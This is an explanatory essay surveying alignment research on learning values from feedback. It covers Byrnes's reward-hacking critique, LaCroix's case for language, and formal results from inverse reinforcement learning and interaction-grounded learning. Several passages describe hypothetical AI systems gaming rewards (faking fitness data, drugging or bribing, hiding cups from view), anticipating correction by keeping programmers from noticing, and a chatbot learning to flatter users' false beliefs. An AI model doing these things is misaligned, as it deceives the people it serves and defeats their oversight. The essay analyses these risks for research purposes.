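Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn from experience. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan would produce a machine indifferent to its users. His first objection is that the machine could improve the measurements it is rewarded for without doing what its users want. A machine rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward counts sleep, the machine could drug the user, and if it counts Spanish exam results, the machine could bribe the examiner.

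User feedback is supposed to correct such mistakes. Byrnes reads the plan, with some hesitation, as a reward built from perhaps a hundred measurements, each with an adjustable weight:

$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_{100} s_{100}$$

Here $s_1$ might be the user's steps and $s_2$ her hours of sleep. When she presses a button marked "good" or "bad", a second learning process changes the weights. Byrnes objects that if every choice of weights rewards something dangerous, choosing among them cleverly does not help. Making the user's approval the only reward does not help either, because a capable machine could then force or manipulate her into approving.

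Silver and Sutton respond that people can correct a bad reward as they go. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern would change the machine's reward long before that. They compare this to how people set each other goals and revise them when someone games the system, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

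Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works today. For example, the programmers of the boat that circled for points can stop it, change the reward and start again. He expects correction to fail once a machine can plan well enough to anticipate it, since keeping its programmers from noticing the problem would let the machine go on collecting points. One reader of his post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable systems. Byrnes replied that they could probably train the cheating out of 2025 models without new ideas, but he worried about later systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part.

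The two sides disagree mainly about whether signs of concern will keep reaching the part of the system that sets the reward. In the household example, the owner's scolding corrects the robot only if she looks behind the sofa, and a robot that predicts her well can choose a better hiding place. Byrnes uses examples to argue that every setting of the weights is dangerous, which falls short of a proof, but Silver and Sutton do not describe a safe setting. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

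### LaCroix's argument for language

Byrnes's complaint is about what the machine ends up wanting. The philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks the deeper trouble is what the machine and its users fail to tell each other. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, sets out his argument in steps:

1. Getting a machine's aims to match people's is a *principal-agent problem*, the economists' term for the trouble that can arise when one party (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act for it.
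2. Such problems come from unequal information, not from conflicting aims as such.
3. The more complex the gap in information, the richer the channel needed to close it.
4. Language is a uniquely rich and flexible channel.

He concludes that robust alignment requires linguistic communication, but he does not think language is enough, because people who share a language often fail to agree.

An employer and a cleaner illustrate the second step. The cleaner wants to go home early, and the employer wants the cups washed. If the employer can see everything, she can offer a contract that pays only for clean cups, and the cleaner will wash them despite their different aims. Problems arise when the cleaner knows something the employer doesn't, such as how good he is at the job, or does something she can't see. They can also arise when both know the truth but no court could verify it. LaCroix concludes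 that misaligned values alone do not create a principal-agent problem.

A principal and an agent can want exactly the same thing and still fail to achieve it. In one thought experiment, the principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both get paid if the guess is right. The agent will probably guess wrong.

The game shows how agents who share aims can still fail because they lack information. The claim that conflicting aims do no harm on their own is much weaker. The cleaner washes the cups because he wants wages that the employer can withhold. An owner who could see everything her robot did, but could neither stop it nor offer it any incentive, would have a serious problem despite having full information. LaCroix says in a note that the result is provable within an economic model, but that one might question how well the model fits the real world. His definition of the alignment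 problem also lists a misaligned objective and unequal information as separate possible causes. So the second step supports counting a lack of information as a possible cause of failure, but not ruling out conflicting values as another.

The move from "a channel" to "language" is also doubtful. Suppose the number in the guessing game is between 1 and 100 and the agent can guess repeatedly. If the principal says only "right" or "wrong", the agent may need 100 guesses. If she says "higher" or "lower", it needs at most seven, because each answer removes about half of the numbers left. Two whistles would close the gap in information as well as the words do, without any grammar, provided that the agent knew the whistles were about the number and what each one meant.

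LaCroix would reply that human values are not a number from 1 to 100. Language can express conditions, exceptions and things that are not present, so it can convey "put the cups away unless the guests are still here", which a whistle cannot. This is a real advantage, but pictures, demonstrations and a long shared history can also convey a lot. LaCroix considers one alternative to language, *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches what people do and infers what reward would explain it. He objects that many different rewards could explain the same behaviour, that people do not always act in their own best interests, and that asking someone what she wants is far quicker than watching her.

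He compares the first of these objections to the rule-following problem in Wittgenstein and Kripke, but that problem affects words as much as behaviour, as the case of "plus" showed. Speed is a good reason to use language where it is available, since in an emergency there may be no time to watch, but it does not show that a patient observer must fail.

LaCroix also argues by analogy with the history of AI. Early programs needed an explicit rule for every action and failed in situations their programmers had not anticipated. Modern systems learn how to act, but programmers still fix the objective, so he expects the objective to be the next part that has to become flexible. But a reward model fitted to people's choices already makes the objective partly flexible, and those people need not say anything. That reward model is usually built on a language model, though, so it does not clearly show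 that values can be conveyed without language.

LaCroix's evidence from human life points towards a more moderate conclusion. Parents raise children who are as intelligent as they are and whom they cannot fully control, and they pass on norms largely by talking. But LaCroix also cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello's view that people can commit themselves to a joint task without complex language if they share enough common ground. They need language more when they share less. A machine shares little with its owner at first, so it would benefit greatly from language. But LaCroix also holds that communication itself partly depends on common knowledge and shared attention, so the same lack of common ground would make language harder for the machine to learn.

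His weaker, fallback claim is that linguistic communication is "highly valuable for aligning values between actors", and his arguments support it well. The strong claim is harder to assess because he does not say what standard alignment must meet to count as robust, and he grants that simple signals are enough for simple values.

LaCroix doubts that large language models supply what he asks for. He holds that they learn the form of language without its meaning, and that readers project understanding onto output that is literally meaningless. He credits RLHF with making language models commercially useful, but distinguishes this from making them share human values. Yet he also says that, for certain forms of misalignment that come from unequal information, his argument requires no more than a functional grasp of language. A model that correctly follows instructions it has never seen before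 would seem to have much of that grasp, whether or not its output has meaning.

LaCroix adds that if a future model understood language and brought AI closer to human values, this would support his claim. The support would be weak, because the claim that alignment requires language would be false only if a machine without language were robustly aligned, and a language model is not such a machine.

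### Feedback that can be wrong

A teacher's signals, in words or not, can also be mistaken. Starting from this problem, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, proposes in *Learning Normativity* (2020) that machines should learn norms the way people learn a language. Children hear slips and half-finished sentences as well as correct ones, and they learn not to copy the slips. Adults can usually tell whether a sentence is right but cannot state all the rules that make it so, and the rules they can state have exceptions. People learn correct English even though no text, rule book or speaker's judgement defines it.

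If no signal is conclusive, a machine should treat "well done" as evidence. Suppose a robot's owner judges correctly nine times in ten and her mistakes are random. Each "well done" then multiplies the odds that the robot acted rightly by nine, and three independent ones for the same act multiply them by $9^3 = 729$. But if she praises the robot whenever the table looks clear from the door, her mistakes are no longer random, and even a thousand evenings of praise will only make the robot more confident that she just wants the table to look clear.

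Demski therefore asks for more than uncertainty. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* argues that a learner must be able to reinterpret feedback, because people have systematic biases. The learner might discover that its teacher's judgements are worse just before lunch, or that by "weird" she sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". It should also keep what it learned from old labels after giving up the categories behind them. For example, if it decides that "fruit or vegetable?" is a poor question, it should not forget everything people told it when they answered it.

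Letting the machine reinterpret feedback is close to treating feedback as communication, since the machine has to work out what the teacher meant. It also removes the fixed target that machine learning normally relies on. Programmers who do not know how to write down human values can have the machine learn them, but then they must specify how it should learn. If they have it learn that as well, the same problem comes up one level higher. Demski proposes a single learner that works at every level at once and applies lessons from one level, such as a preference for simple explanations, to the others. He warns that a machine free to reinterpret feedback could do so to suit itself, so it would have to start out with benign habits of interpretation.

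People who doubt that instructions must come first can point to language learning. Demski notes that children are usually fluent before anyone teaches them explicit grammar. But children start with human reactions and hear many speakers, whose mistakes partly cancel out. A household robot with one owner has neither advantage, and her mistaken feedback about a clear table may be the only evidence it gets.

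### Pointing at what people mean

To reinterpret its owner's praise, a machine must first identify her as the one who means something by it. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) describes his failed attempt to treat this as a separate skill. He began with a machine in three parts. One part learns how the world works, another learns from labelled examples which situations are good, and a third looks for plans that lead to situations the machine classes as good. The weakness of this design is that many categories fit the examples, and the machine is unlikely to learn the one people have in mind. Steiner thought that the machine lacked a skill of reference, the ability to infer what is meant from an act of pointing, and that he could train this skill separately and add it to the machine.

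His training method was a game in which the machine sees some objects and has to find the category that would be obvious to a human. He compared it to talking with an ancient Roman. A few gestures would pick out horses, because a Roman already has a short way of thinking about horses. Explaining potassium-40 would take many lessons, though it is physically much simpler than a horse. If a machine found the same things easy to think about as people do, it would need few examples.

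Even a machine with human-like preferences would eventually find that the category "things that humans would give as examples" fits the examples better than any other. If people sometimes mistake a plastic strawberry for a real one, that category includes some plastic strawberries, even though they are not strawberries.

Steiner then considered making the game cooperative. The machine would assume that another player was choosing examples to get a concept across, an idea he borrowed from an existing mathematical model of cooperation between a person and a machine. If that player never offers plastic strawberries, the machine can infer that they don't count. This works only if the machine takes the other player to be the humans, and not the whole process that produces the examples, which includes their mistakes. But telling the machine which part of the world to treat as the other player is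 itself an act of reference, so the machine would already need the skill that the game was supposed to teach it.

Steiner concluded that a machine needs a deep model of people before it can learn what they refer to, but he had no complete proposal for building one. Even a good model might contain no single item labelled "values", since what people judge good depends on context, as does what they would call a heap. Steiner describes designs that failed and does not prove that every design must fail. Still, his account is a problem for the view that a machine need only treat feedback as a message, because the machine must also work out that the message comes from its owner and not from, say, the owner together with a faulty microphone.

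The same trouble appears when a machine meets things unlike any of its examples. A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning*, an earlier online essay, imagined training a machine with great engineering skill on millions of good and bad burritos, then asking it to make a good one. It might make a burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside. None of the bad examples had this defect, so the burrito would resemble the good ones in every respect the machine had learned to check. The essay's author replied that a machine might do better if it could also watch what happens to people who eat burritos.

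In *Robert Miles's Shortform*, Miles (2022) argues that teaching a machine only factual concepts, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and leaving value judgements to people cannot avoid the problem in sufficiently strange situations. When people meet something that does not fit their concepts, they revise the concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. Suppose a robot grinds up a cup and can print an identical one on demand. The owner may say that she still has the cup if she cares only about having something to drink from, but she will say that the robot destroyed it if it was her grandmother's. The machine could not predict her answer from any number of factual questions about ordinary cups.

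Miles argues for this claim but does not prove it. It is plausible for cases as odd as the printed cup but matters much less for ordinary dishes. If he is right, this is a reason against teaching a machine language first and values afterwards, because knowing how to extend a word like "cup" to new objects already requires some knowledge of what people value.

Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* argues that a machine that is good at language would be unlikely to behave well if someone told it to "do the right thing", partly because people's examples leave things out. If eighteen things matter and only seventeen of them vary in the examples, the machine cannot learn about the eighteenth. A commenter replied that complicated values may just take more examples to learn. He also thought that a machine need not treat "right" as a quantity to maximise, and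 could instead hold a set of tentative and incomplete views, along with firm ones against violating people's autonomy.

### Knowing and caring

A machine that learned exactly what its owner means by "right" and "tidy" would still need a reason to act on this knowledge. In *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), Rob Bensinger answered people who thought that a superintelligent machine would be too clever to misunderstand its makers. He agreed that it would understand them, but argued that it would act on the goals they gave it at the beginning, when they could not yet state their values precisely. Understanding those values later would not make it adopt them. The makers could give it the goal of doing what they mean, but they would have to do so at the beginning.

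Ten years later, language models could discuss human values in detail. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) argued that this should change minds about how hard it is to specify what people value, a difficulty Bensinger's colleagues had long stressed. GPT-4 could judge outcomes much as an ordinary person would, so Barnett thought developers could now obtain something close to a written-out account of human values. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people Barnett was criticising, replied that the hard part had always been getting values into a machine's preferences, not into its understanding of the world.

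Byrnes notes that programmers write reward functions in code, not English, which used to mean defining "tidy" in code. A developer can now ask a language model whether a kitchen is tidy and use its answer as the reward, which makes the goal much easier to state. But Byrnes argues that a machine can still game a reward that relies on a learned judge, though in different ways. A robot rewarded for the judge's approval has an incentive to find kitchens that the judge wrongly calls tidy.

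Byrnes uses an everyday example to show that knowing what someone wants is different from caring about it. If you see Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream a few minutes later, you learn what he wanted and how he got it, but you have no reason to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Similarly, hunters think carefully about what their prey wants without caring about the prey. Most people do take on some of the wants of those around them, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which nobody yet knows how to build into a machine.

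Byrnes makes an exception for language models. In pretraining, a model that sees people write a certain word in a certain context becomes more likely to write that word itself. Knowledge of what people want still does not produce the behaviour, but the same training both teaches the model how considerate people talk and makes it talk that way, so it needs no motive to imitate them. Byrnes therefore takes the apparent niceness of current models as some evidence that they are nice, with several reservations. He expects the effect to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's abilities.

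*What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), part of an online introduction to AI alignment, considers what an AI might learn from reward alone. It describes a hypothetical chatbot with a component called a *critic*, which learns from human ratings to predict how much reward each possible answer will earn, and the chatbot gives the answers that the critic scores highly. Another component already represents what is true and, because it predicts the user's replies, what the user believes. The trainers want honesty, so they hope the critic will give high scores to answers that match what the chatbot represents as true, but it could equally well give them to answers that match what the user believes.

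Suppose a user asks 100 questions, holds a false belief about five of them, and rewards whatever sounds true to her. A model could learn either to answer honestly or to say what the user believes. Both rules lead to the same answer on 95 questions, but on the other five, only the second earns reward. Since neither rule is much more complicated than the other, training would favour the second, and more feedback from the same user would only reinforce it.

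The essay advises taking this analysis "with a grain of salt", since a real critic might learn something much messier than either rule. Current language models also have no separate critic of this kind and begin by imitating human reasoning. But the chatbot in the example could know exactly what "be honest" means and still learn to flatter, just as a language model may cheat on a task it understands. Better-informed raters would leave fewer questions on which the two rules differ, and the essay discusses using other AI systems to help them. A learner of the kind Demski describes could also recognise the five mistaken ratings as mistakes, but it would act on that knowledge only if its training had made it care more about what the user meant than about the rating she gave.

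## Mathematical results on what feedback can reveal

A machine can discount its teacher's mistakes only if it can tell which judgements are mistaken. Computer scientists first encountered this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from her behaviour. Their results are also relevant to feedback, because giving feedback is also behaviour, and a person may do it badly.

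### Goals and errors

Suppose a robot watches its owner carry cups from the table to the cupboard, always passing the window on the way. Even if she never makes a mistake, her behaviour doesn't show whether she wants the cups in the cupboard or wants to look out of the window. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since every action would then be equally good. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inferring a reward from behaviour. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, early methods picked the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to choose among the rewards that fit, but it doesn't guarantee the right one.

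Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding five to each does not change which behaviour is best. The ambiguity about the window matters, but someone can remove it by moving the cupboard and watching the owner again. The attic example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* suggests that the machine is at risk of error when two rewards that both fit the evidence rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

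Different kinds of feedback rule out different rewards. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a reward as a set of weights and maps which weights remain possible after each kind of feedback, both when the amount of feedback is small and when it is unlimited. For example, if the owner prefers safe cups to a clear table, that rules out every set of weights in which a clear table counts for more than safe cups.

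These methods assume that the person acts perfectly, or at least that her mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

Someone who always picks X over Y may want X and choose well, want Y but always take what she wants less, or have no preference and pick X out of habit. The general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. Watching her for longer would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do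 in every situation.

A machine that doesn't know what a person wants can serve her badly. Suppose it must give her X or Y, and getting the one she wants is worth 1 to her while getting the other is worth −1. If it gives her X when she wanted Y, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, whichever she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem that generalises this: whatever the machine does, there is some reward it cannot rule out under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

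Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Given any explanation of someone's behaviour, one can reverse everything she wants and then add an instruction that she pursues the opposite of what she wants. The behaviour is the same, and the program is only a few characters longer. Data from more people would not help, because one extra instruction could reverse everyone's wants at once.

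The simplest explanations are also useless. One of them gives a person a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. If she burns her toast every Tuesday because her sister phones, this explanation implies that she wants burnt toast on Tuesdays. A realistic explanation has to separate what she wants from the effect of the phone call, which takes a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and a full explanation would have to account for why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the realistic explanation is longer than the useless ones. Length also depends on the programming language in which an explanation is written, and they exclude unreasonable languages without defining exactly what makes a language reasonable.

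People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as choosing well, and that nobody could learn these *normative assumptions* from observation alone. RLHF has one built in, because the formula that developers use to fit a reward model assumes that a person is more likely to choose the answer with the higher score. If developers reversed one sign in the formula, the same comparisons would fit just as well with every score negated.

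This result counts strongly against learning what people want from data without assumptions, but it is weak evidence that instructions must come first. Saying "tidy up" is also behavior, and an owner with a perverse enough planner would say it because she wants a mess. The problem, like Kripke's quus, affects words as much as praise. Someone has to supply an assumption about the teacher, but it need not involve language.

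### Feedback from someone who is misinformed

A machine can learn from mistaken feedback if its training accounts for what the evaluator got wrong. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such approval as approval of what the evaluator believed had happened. If she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her approval shows that she likes grasping, and training can encourage grasping.

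Their theory describes an outcome by its *features*, the things a person cares about. Suppose a household robot's owner cares about two, a clear table, worth $c$ to her, and safe cups, worth $s$. She judges by the features she believes are present:

$$\text{approval} = c \times (\text{table seems clear}) + s \times (\text{cups seem safe})$$

When the robot puts the cups in the cupboard, both terms count and she gives 5. When it hides them behind the sofa, she believes the same things and gives 5 again. The robot learns only that $c + s = 5$, which is true if the table is worth 1 and the cups 4, but also if she cares only about the table. Then she looks behind the sofa, sees a clear table and cups in danger, and gives 1, so $c = 1$ and $s = 4$. The robot can now work out that hiding the cups behind the fridge is worth 1 to her, even though she never looks there and would have given it 5.

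Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the teacher's beliefs are varied enough. This means that adding and scaling the combinations of features she believes she sees must be able to produce every combination that can occur. The robot must also know what she believes each time, and the theorem assumes that the robot knows everything about how she gives feedback except how much she values each feature. Lang and Forré think this is unrealistic, and show that a less exact model of her beliefs can be enough if it is flexible enough to represent the true one. They suggest building it from large pretrained models, but have not tested this. A machine that got its model of people this way would not be learning from feedback alone.

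### Blip and blop

The owner's robot knew that 5 was better than 1, but a learner may not know which signals are positive. It then has to learn the task and the meaning of the feedback together.

Suppose there are four buttons, and a teacher wants the learner to press one particular button. After each press she says "blip" or "blop". One word means yes and the other means no, but the learner doesn't know which. Four possible buttons and two possible ways to assign the words make eight hypotheses.

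| Button pressed | Teacher's word | Hypotheses that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blip | Four: button 1 if "blip" means yes; button 2, 3 or 4 if "blop" means yes |
| 2 | blop | Two: button 1 if "blip" means yes; button 2 if "blop" means yes |
| 3 | blop | One: button 1, and "blip" means yes |

After three presses the learner knows both what the teacher wants and what her words mean, and nobody has explained either.

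This fails with only two buttons. If button 1 gets "blip" and button 2 gets "blop", either the teacher wants button 1 and "blip" means yes, or she wants button 2 and "blop" means yes. Both hypotheses predict the same words for every future press, so more presses can't distinguish them. The same reversal occurs in the choice between X and Y.

Four buttons were enough for the learner to work out the code because it assumed that the teacher wanted exactly one, so "yes" had to be the rarer word. Without that assumption, "blip, blop, blop, blop" could also come from a teacher who wants buttons 2, 3 and 4 and says "blop" for yes. If the learner knew instead that she wanted exactly two of the four, it still couldn't tell which word meant "yes", because a teacher who wanted the other two buttons and used the words with opposite meanings would give the same feedback.

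It also assumed that each word was about the latest press and always had the same meaning, and that the teacher made no mistakes. So the learner needed no vocabulary, but it treated the sounds as a message and had rough information about what kind of thing a teacher might want.

### Signals without labels

This puzzle is a practical problem for brain-computer interfaces, which have to learn which patterns of brain activity mean yes and which mean no for each user. An interface needs examples labelled with what the user meant, but it cannot get those labels from her until it can read her signals. Engineers usually avoid the problem by running a tedious calibration session in which they tell the user what to think.

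Grizou (2019), in *The Open Vault Challenge*, used a vault with a four-digit code to demonstrate a way to skip the session. The screen colours some digits yellow and the others grey. The user looks at the digit she has in mind and presses a button for its colour, but the buttons are unmarked and only she knows which colour each one stands for. The vault works out both the digit and the colour each button stands for.

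The vault tests each digit for consistency with the user's button presses. Suppose she is thinking of 3 and uses the left button for yellow. Every time she pressed the left button, 3 was yellow, but 7 was sometimes yellow and sometimes grey. If her digit were 7, the button would have no fixed meaning. The vault keeps the digit that makes her presses most consistent.

The two-button problem can be avoided here because the vault controls the digits' colours. A wrong digit can remain a candidate only if its colour always matches the right digit's or always differs from it. If the vault coloured each digit at random, the chance of a particular wrong digit remaining after ten rounds would be 2 in 1,024. The method also works with signals less tidy than button presses. In other versions, users click anywhere on a blank area or speak any words in any language, and the vault trains a separate classifier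 for each hypothesis to find the hypothesis that fits the signals.

Grizou first demonstrated the approach with a robot that had to identify which arrangement of cubes a user had in mind. With Manuel Lopes, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others, he extended it in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014) to cases where a machine uses human feedback to solve a task while learning what the feedback means. This work assumes that the robot has a limited set of hypotheses about the task and that one of them is right, as Grizou states in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*. The vault, for example, considers only digits, so if the user were thinking of a letter, it would still look for the digit most consistent with her feedback.

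A machine can also learn in the reverse order, using feedback it already understands to work out what instructions mean. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) trained a robot with rewards for doing its task, "correct" or "wrong" from a teacher, and gestures that it recognised as instructions but could not interpret. Suppose the teacher makes the same gesture at several junctions in a maze, and turning left earns a reward at each. The robot learns that the gesture means "turn left" and can follow it at a new junction before receiving any reward there. This method sped up learning in simulated sorting and maze tasks and on a real robot, and it reduced the number of signals the teacher had to give.

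Here the robot learns what an instruction means from reward. But it started with a list of actions and was set up to treat certain signals as instructions, each standing for one action on that list. A neural network trained on praise has no such list that an engineer could inspect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its research agenda *Learning Theory* that how a network behaves beyond its training data depends on the details of its design and training.

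### Interaction-grounded learning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of this puzzle. In each round, the learner sees a situation, chooses one of $K$ actions and receives a response, which could be a gesture, a sound or a recording of brain activity. The learner never observes whether the action was right. It has to find both a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a decoder that estimates success from the responses.

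It can't simply look for the policy and decoder that report the most success, because a decoder that reads every response as "yes" would win. Xie and colleagues therefore compare the policy with random choice, and they show that the difference in decoded success is a product:

$$\text{score} = (V - V_{\text{random}}) \times D$$

Here $V$ is how often the policy is right, and $V_{\text{random}}$ is how often random choice is right. $D$ measures the decoder, from 1 if it always reads responses correctly to −1 if it always reads them backwards. The learner can calculate the score without knowing any of the three.

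The worst policy with a backwards decoder also gets a positive score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. With four buttons and one right answer, random pressing succeeds a quarter of the time. The best policy with the correct decoder scores $(1 - \tfrac14) \times 1 = \tfrac34$, and the worst policy with the backwards decoder scores $(0 - \tfrac14) \times (-1) = \tfrac14$, so the learner correctly picks the first pair. With two buttons, both pairs score $\tfrac12$, so the learner can't use the score to choose between them.

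The theorem assumes three things: the response carries information about success, random actions usually fail, and the response depends only on whether the action succeeded. A teacher who says "blip" cheerfully for one button and wearily for another violates the third assumption.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The learner guessed the digit in each image and received another image in reply, a handwritten 1 if the guess was right and a handwritten 0 if it was wrong, but nobody told it which reply meant right. After 60,000 examples, it identified 82% of new digits correctly, compared with 86% for a learner told directly whether each guess was right and 91% for one given the correct answers.

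In general, a learner can't work out what responses mean by sorting them into groules without considering its own actions. For example, the game could have ten versions. In the first, a picture of a 0 means "right" and any other digit means "wrong"; in the second, a 1 means "right"; and so on. A learner that guesses at random receives every digit equally often in all ten versions, so only the connection between its actions and the responses distinguishes them.

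Later work relaxed the assumption that responses depend only on success, but each time needed another assumption in its place. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who imagines a number while a machine displays guesses at it. A scan of her brain reflects both the number she sees and her reaction to whether it is correct. The paper's method allows the response to depend on the action in any way. However, for each action, the learner must know some way of choosing it that is right either clearly more or clearly less than half the time, and must know which.

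They also prove that some such assumption is necessary. A response that only repeats the situation and the action may contain everything that determines success and still give the learner no new information. And for any world in which the learner receives informative responses, there is another where success and failure are swapped but each action gets the same response as in the first.

Users also differ, so one may say "blip" for yes while another says "blop". Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. Their learner first acts at random and estimates how well each response reveals which action came before it. In the button game, "blip" reveals that the press was button 1, while "blop" leaves three possibilities, so "blip" must mean yes. This method requires the chances of success across all $K$ actions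 to add up to less than $K/2$, and at least one action to have a good enough chance. One right button out of four meets the first condition, but one out of two does not. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner's total loss compared with the best policy grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, extends the theory to tasks with several steps, such as a conversation that the user judges only at the end. In these tasks, the learner may get stuck in a state where every action does equally well, like a chatbot that can now only give useless answers. The user responds the same way whatever the learner does there, so the learner cannot tell whether all its actions are good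 or all are bad, which it needs to know to decide whether to avoid the state. Zhang and colleagues show that the designer must supply the value of such a state, for example by giving "I don't know" a score of zero.

Together these papers show that a learner can work out what feedback means without any language. But in all of them the learner must still assume something about success, such as that most actions are wrong. That assumption is reasonable for guessing digits, but less so for helping in a kitchen, where most of what a helper might do in a given minute is acceptable.

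### Signals chosen to inform

In the results so far, the teacher reacts to whatever the learner does. A person who wants to be understood also chooses what to say, and the learner can draw information from that choice. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed giving machines a *communication prior*, an initial assumption that someone is trying to tell them something. The learner then interprets a signal as one the teacher chose because she expected it to be informative.

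Suppose an owner wants her robot to put away either the cups only or all the crockery, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. There is one cup and one plate on the table, and she teaches the robot by putting one of them, the cup, in the cupboard herself. If she picked at random among the things she wanted put away, she was certain to pick the cup if she wanted only cups, and had a one in two chance of picking it if she wanted all the crockery, so the odds are now two to one for cups only. If she instead chose the example to inform the robot, it can conclude that she wants only the cups, because if she had wanted all the crockery she would have picked the plate, which would have ruled out cups only.

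The pragmatic listener in the mushroom study reasons about words in much the same way. Wentworth proposes applying this reasoning to anything a person supplies to shape a machine, including its training data. In principle it could also cover the machine's own program, which someone wrote for a purpose too, and the machine might then recognise a programming error as an error.

The reasoning is circular, because the teacher chooses her signal by predicting how the learner will read it, and the learner reads it by predicting how she chose. The learner can start by assuming she expects a simple reading, then work out what she would choose and revise its own reading. How well this works depends on that first assumption. People are also imperfect communicators, so the machine needs a rough model of what a real person would expect her signal to convey. If designers fix that model permanently, the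 machine may never correct the model's mistakes. An owner who picked up the cup because it was nearest would mislead this robot more than she would mislead a robot that treated her choice as random.

A communication prior would not solve the two-button game. A teacher who wants button 1 and says "blip" for yes would send the same signals as a teacher who wants button 2 and says "blop" for yes, however hard they both tried to help. The prior helps only when people who want different things would act differently.

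### How much a signal can carry

Even a cooperative teacher who can use only two words conveys a limited amount of information with each one. Information theory measures information in *bits*, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Telling apart the eight hypotheses in the button game takes three bits, two for the button and one for the code. Each of the teacher's three words halved the number of remaining hypotheses, so she conveyed as much as anyone could in three yes-or-no signals.

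When there are many possible tasks, naming the right one is far more efficient than finding it through feedback. Picking one of $N$ equally likely tasks takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so naming one of 1,024 tasks conveys ten bits. If the learner instead tries the tasks one at a time and is told "yes" or "no", the first answer will almost certainly be "no", so it conveys about 0.01 bits on average. Finding the right task this way takes around 500 attempts on average.

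But a name conveys ten bits only to someone who already knows what it stands for. There are so many ways to match 1,024 names to 1,024 tasks that identifying the right one takes about 8,800 bits. With only two names, "blip" and "blop", it takes one bit. Instructions are an efficient way to specify tasks once teacher and learner share a code, but establishing a large arbitrary code takes far more information than a single instruction conveys.

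Grammar greatly reduces the information the learner needs. Suppose the tasks all have the form "put this object in that place", with 32 objects and 32 places. The same 1,024 tasks then need only 64 words, and matching them to their meanings takes about 235 bits. But the learner must already know how to combine the two words, and must divide the kitchen into the same objects and places as the teacher.

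Feedback in sentences can also carry much more information than a score. The comment "Not there, the cat knocks things off that shelf" rules out many actions at once and reveals part of the owner's reasoning. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) studies when a learner can do well from such comments without seeing a reward. It gives the learner a way to check any hypothesis against what the teacher said, and such checking already requires a good deal of understanding. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) treats comments as evidence of a user's hidden requirements and assumes those requirements belong to a class the learner can search.

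## How people give and read feedback

A communication prior helps a machine only if its teachers choose their signals to inform it. Psychologists have tested whether people do this when they can teach only with reward and punishment.

### Training a virtual dog

Suppose a dog is three steps from a door, and its teacher gives +2 for every step towards the door and −1 for every step back. Walking straight in earns 6 and ends the lesson. Going back and forth for twenty steps earns 10, because ten steps forward add 20 and ten steps back take away 10. Each further round trip adds a point, so a dog that only wants to collect rewards, and expects the lesson to continue, never goes in. A dog that treats each number as a comment on its last step learns that steps forward are right and steps back are wrong, and it reaches the door.

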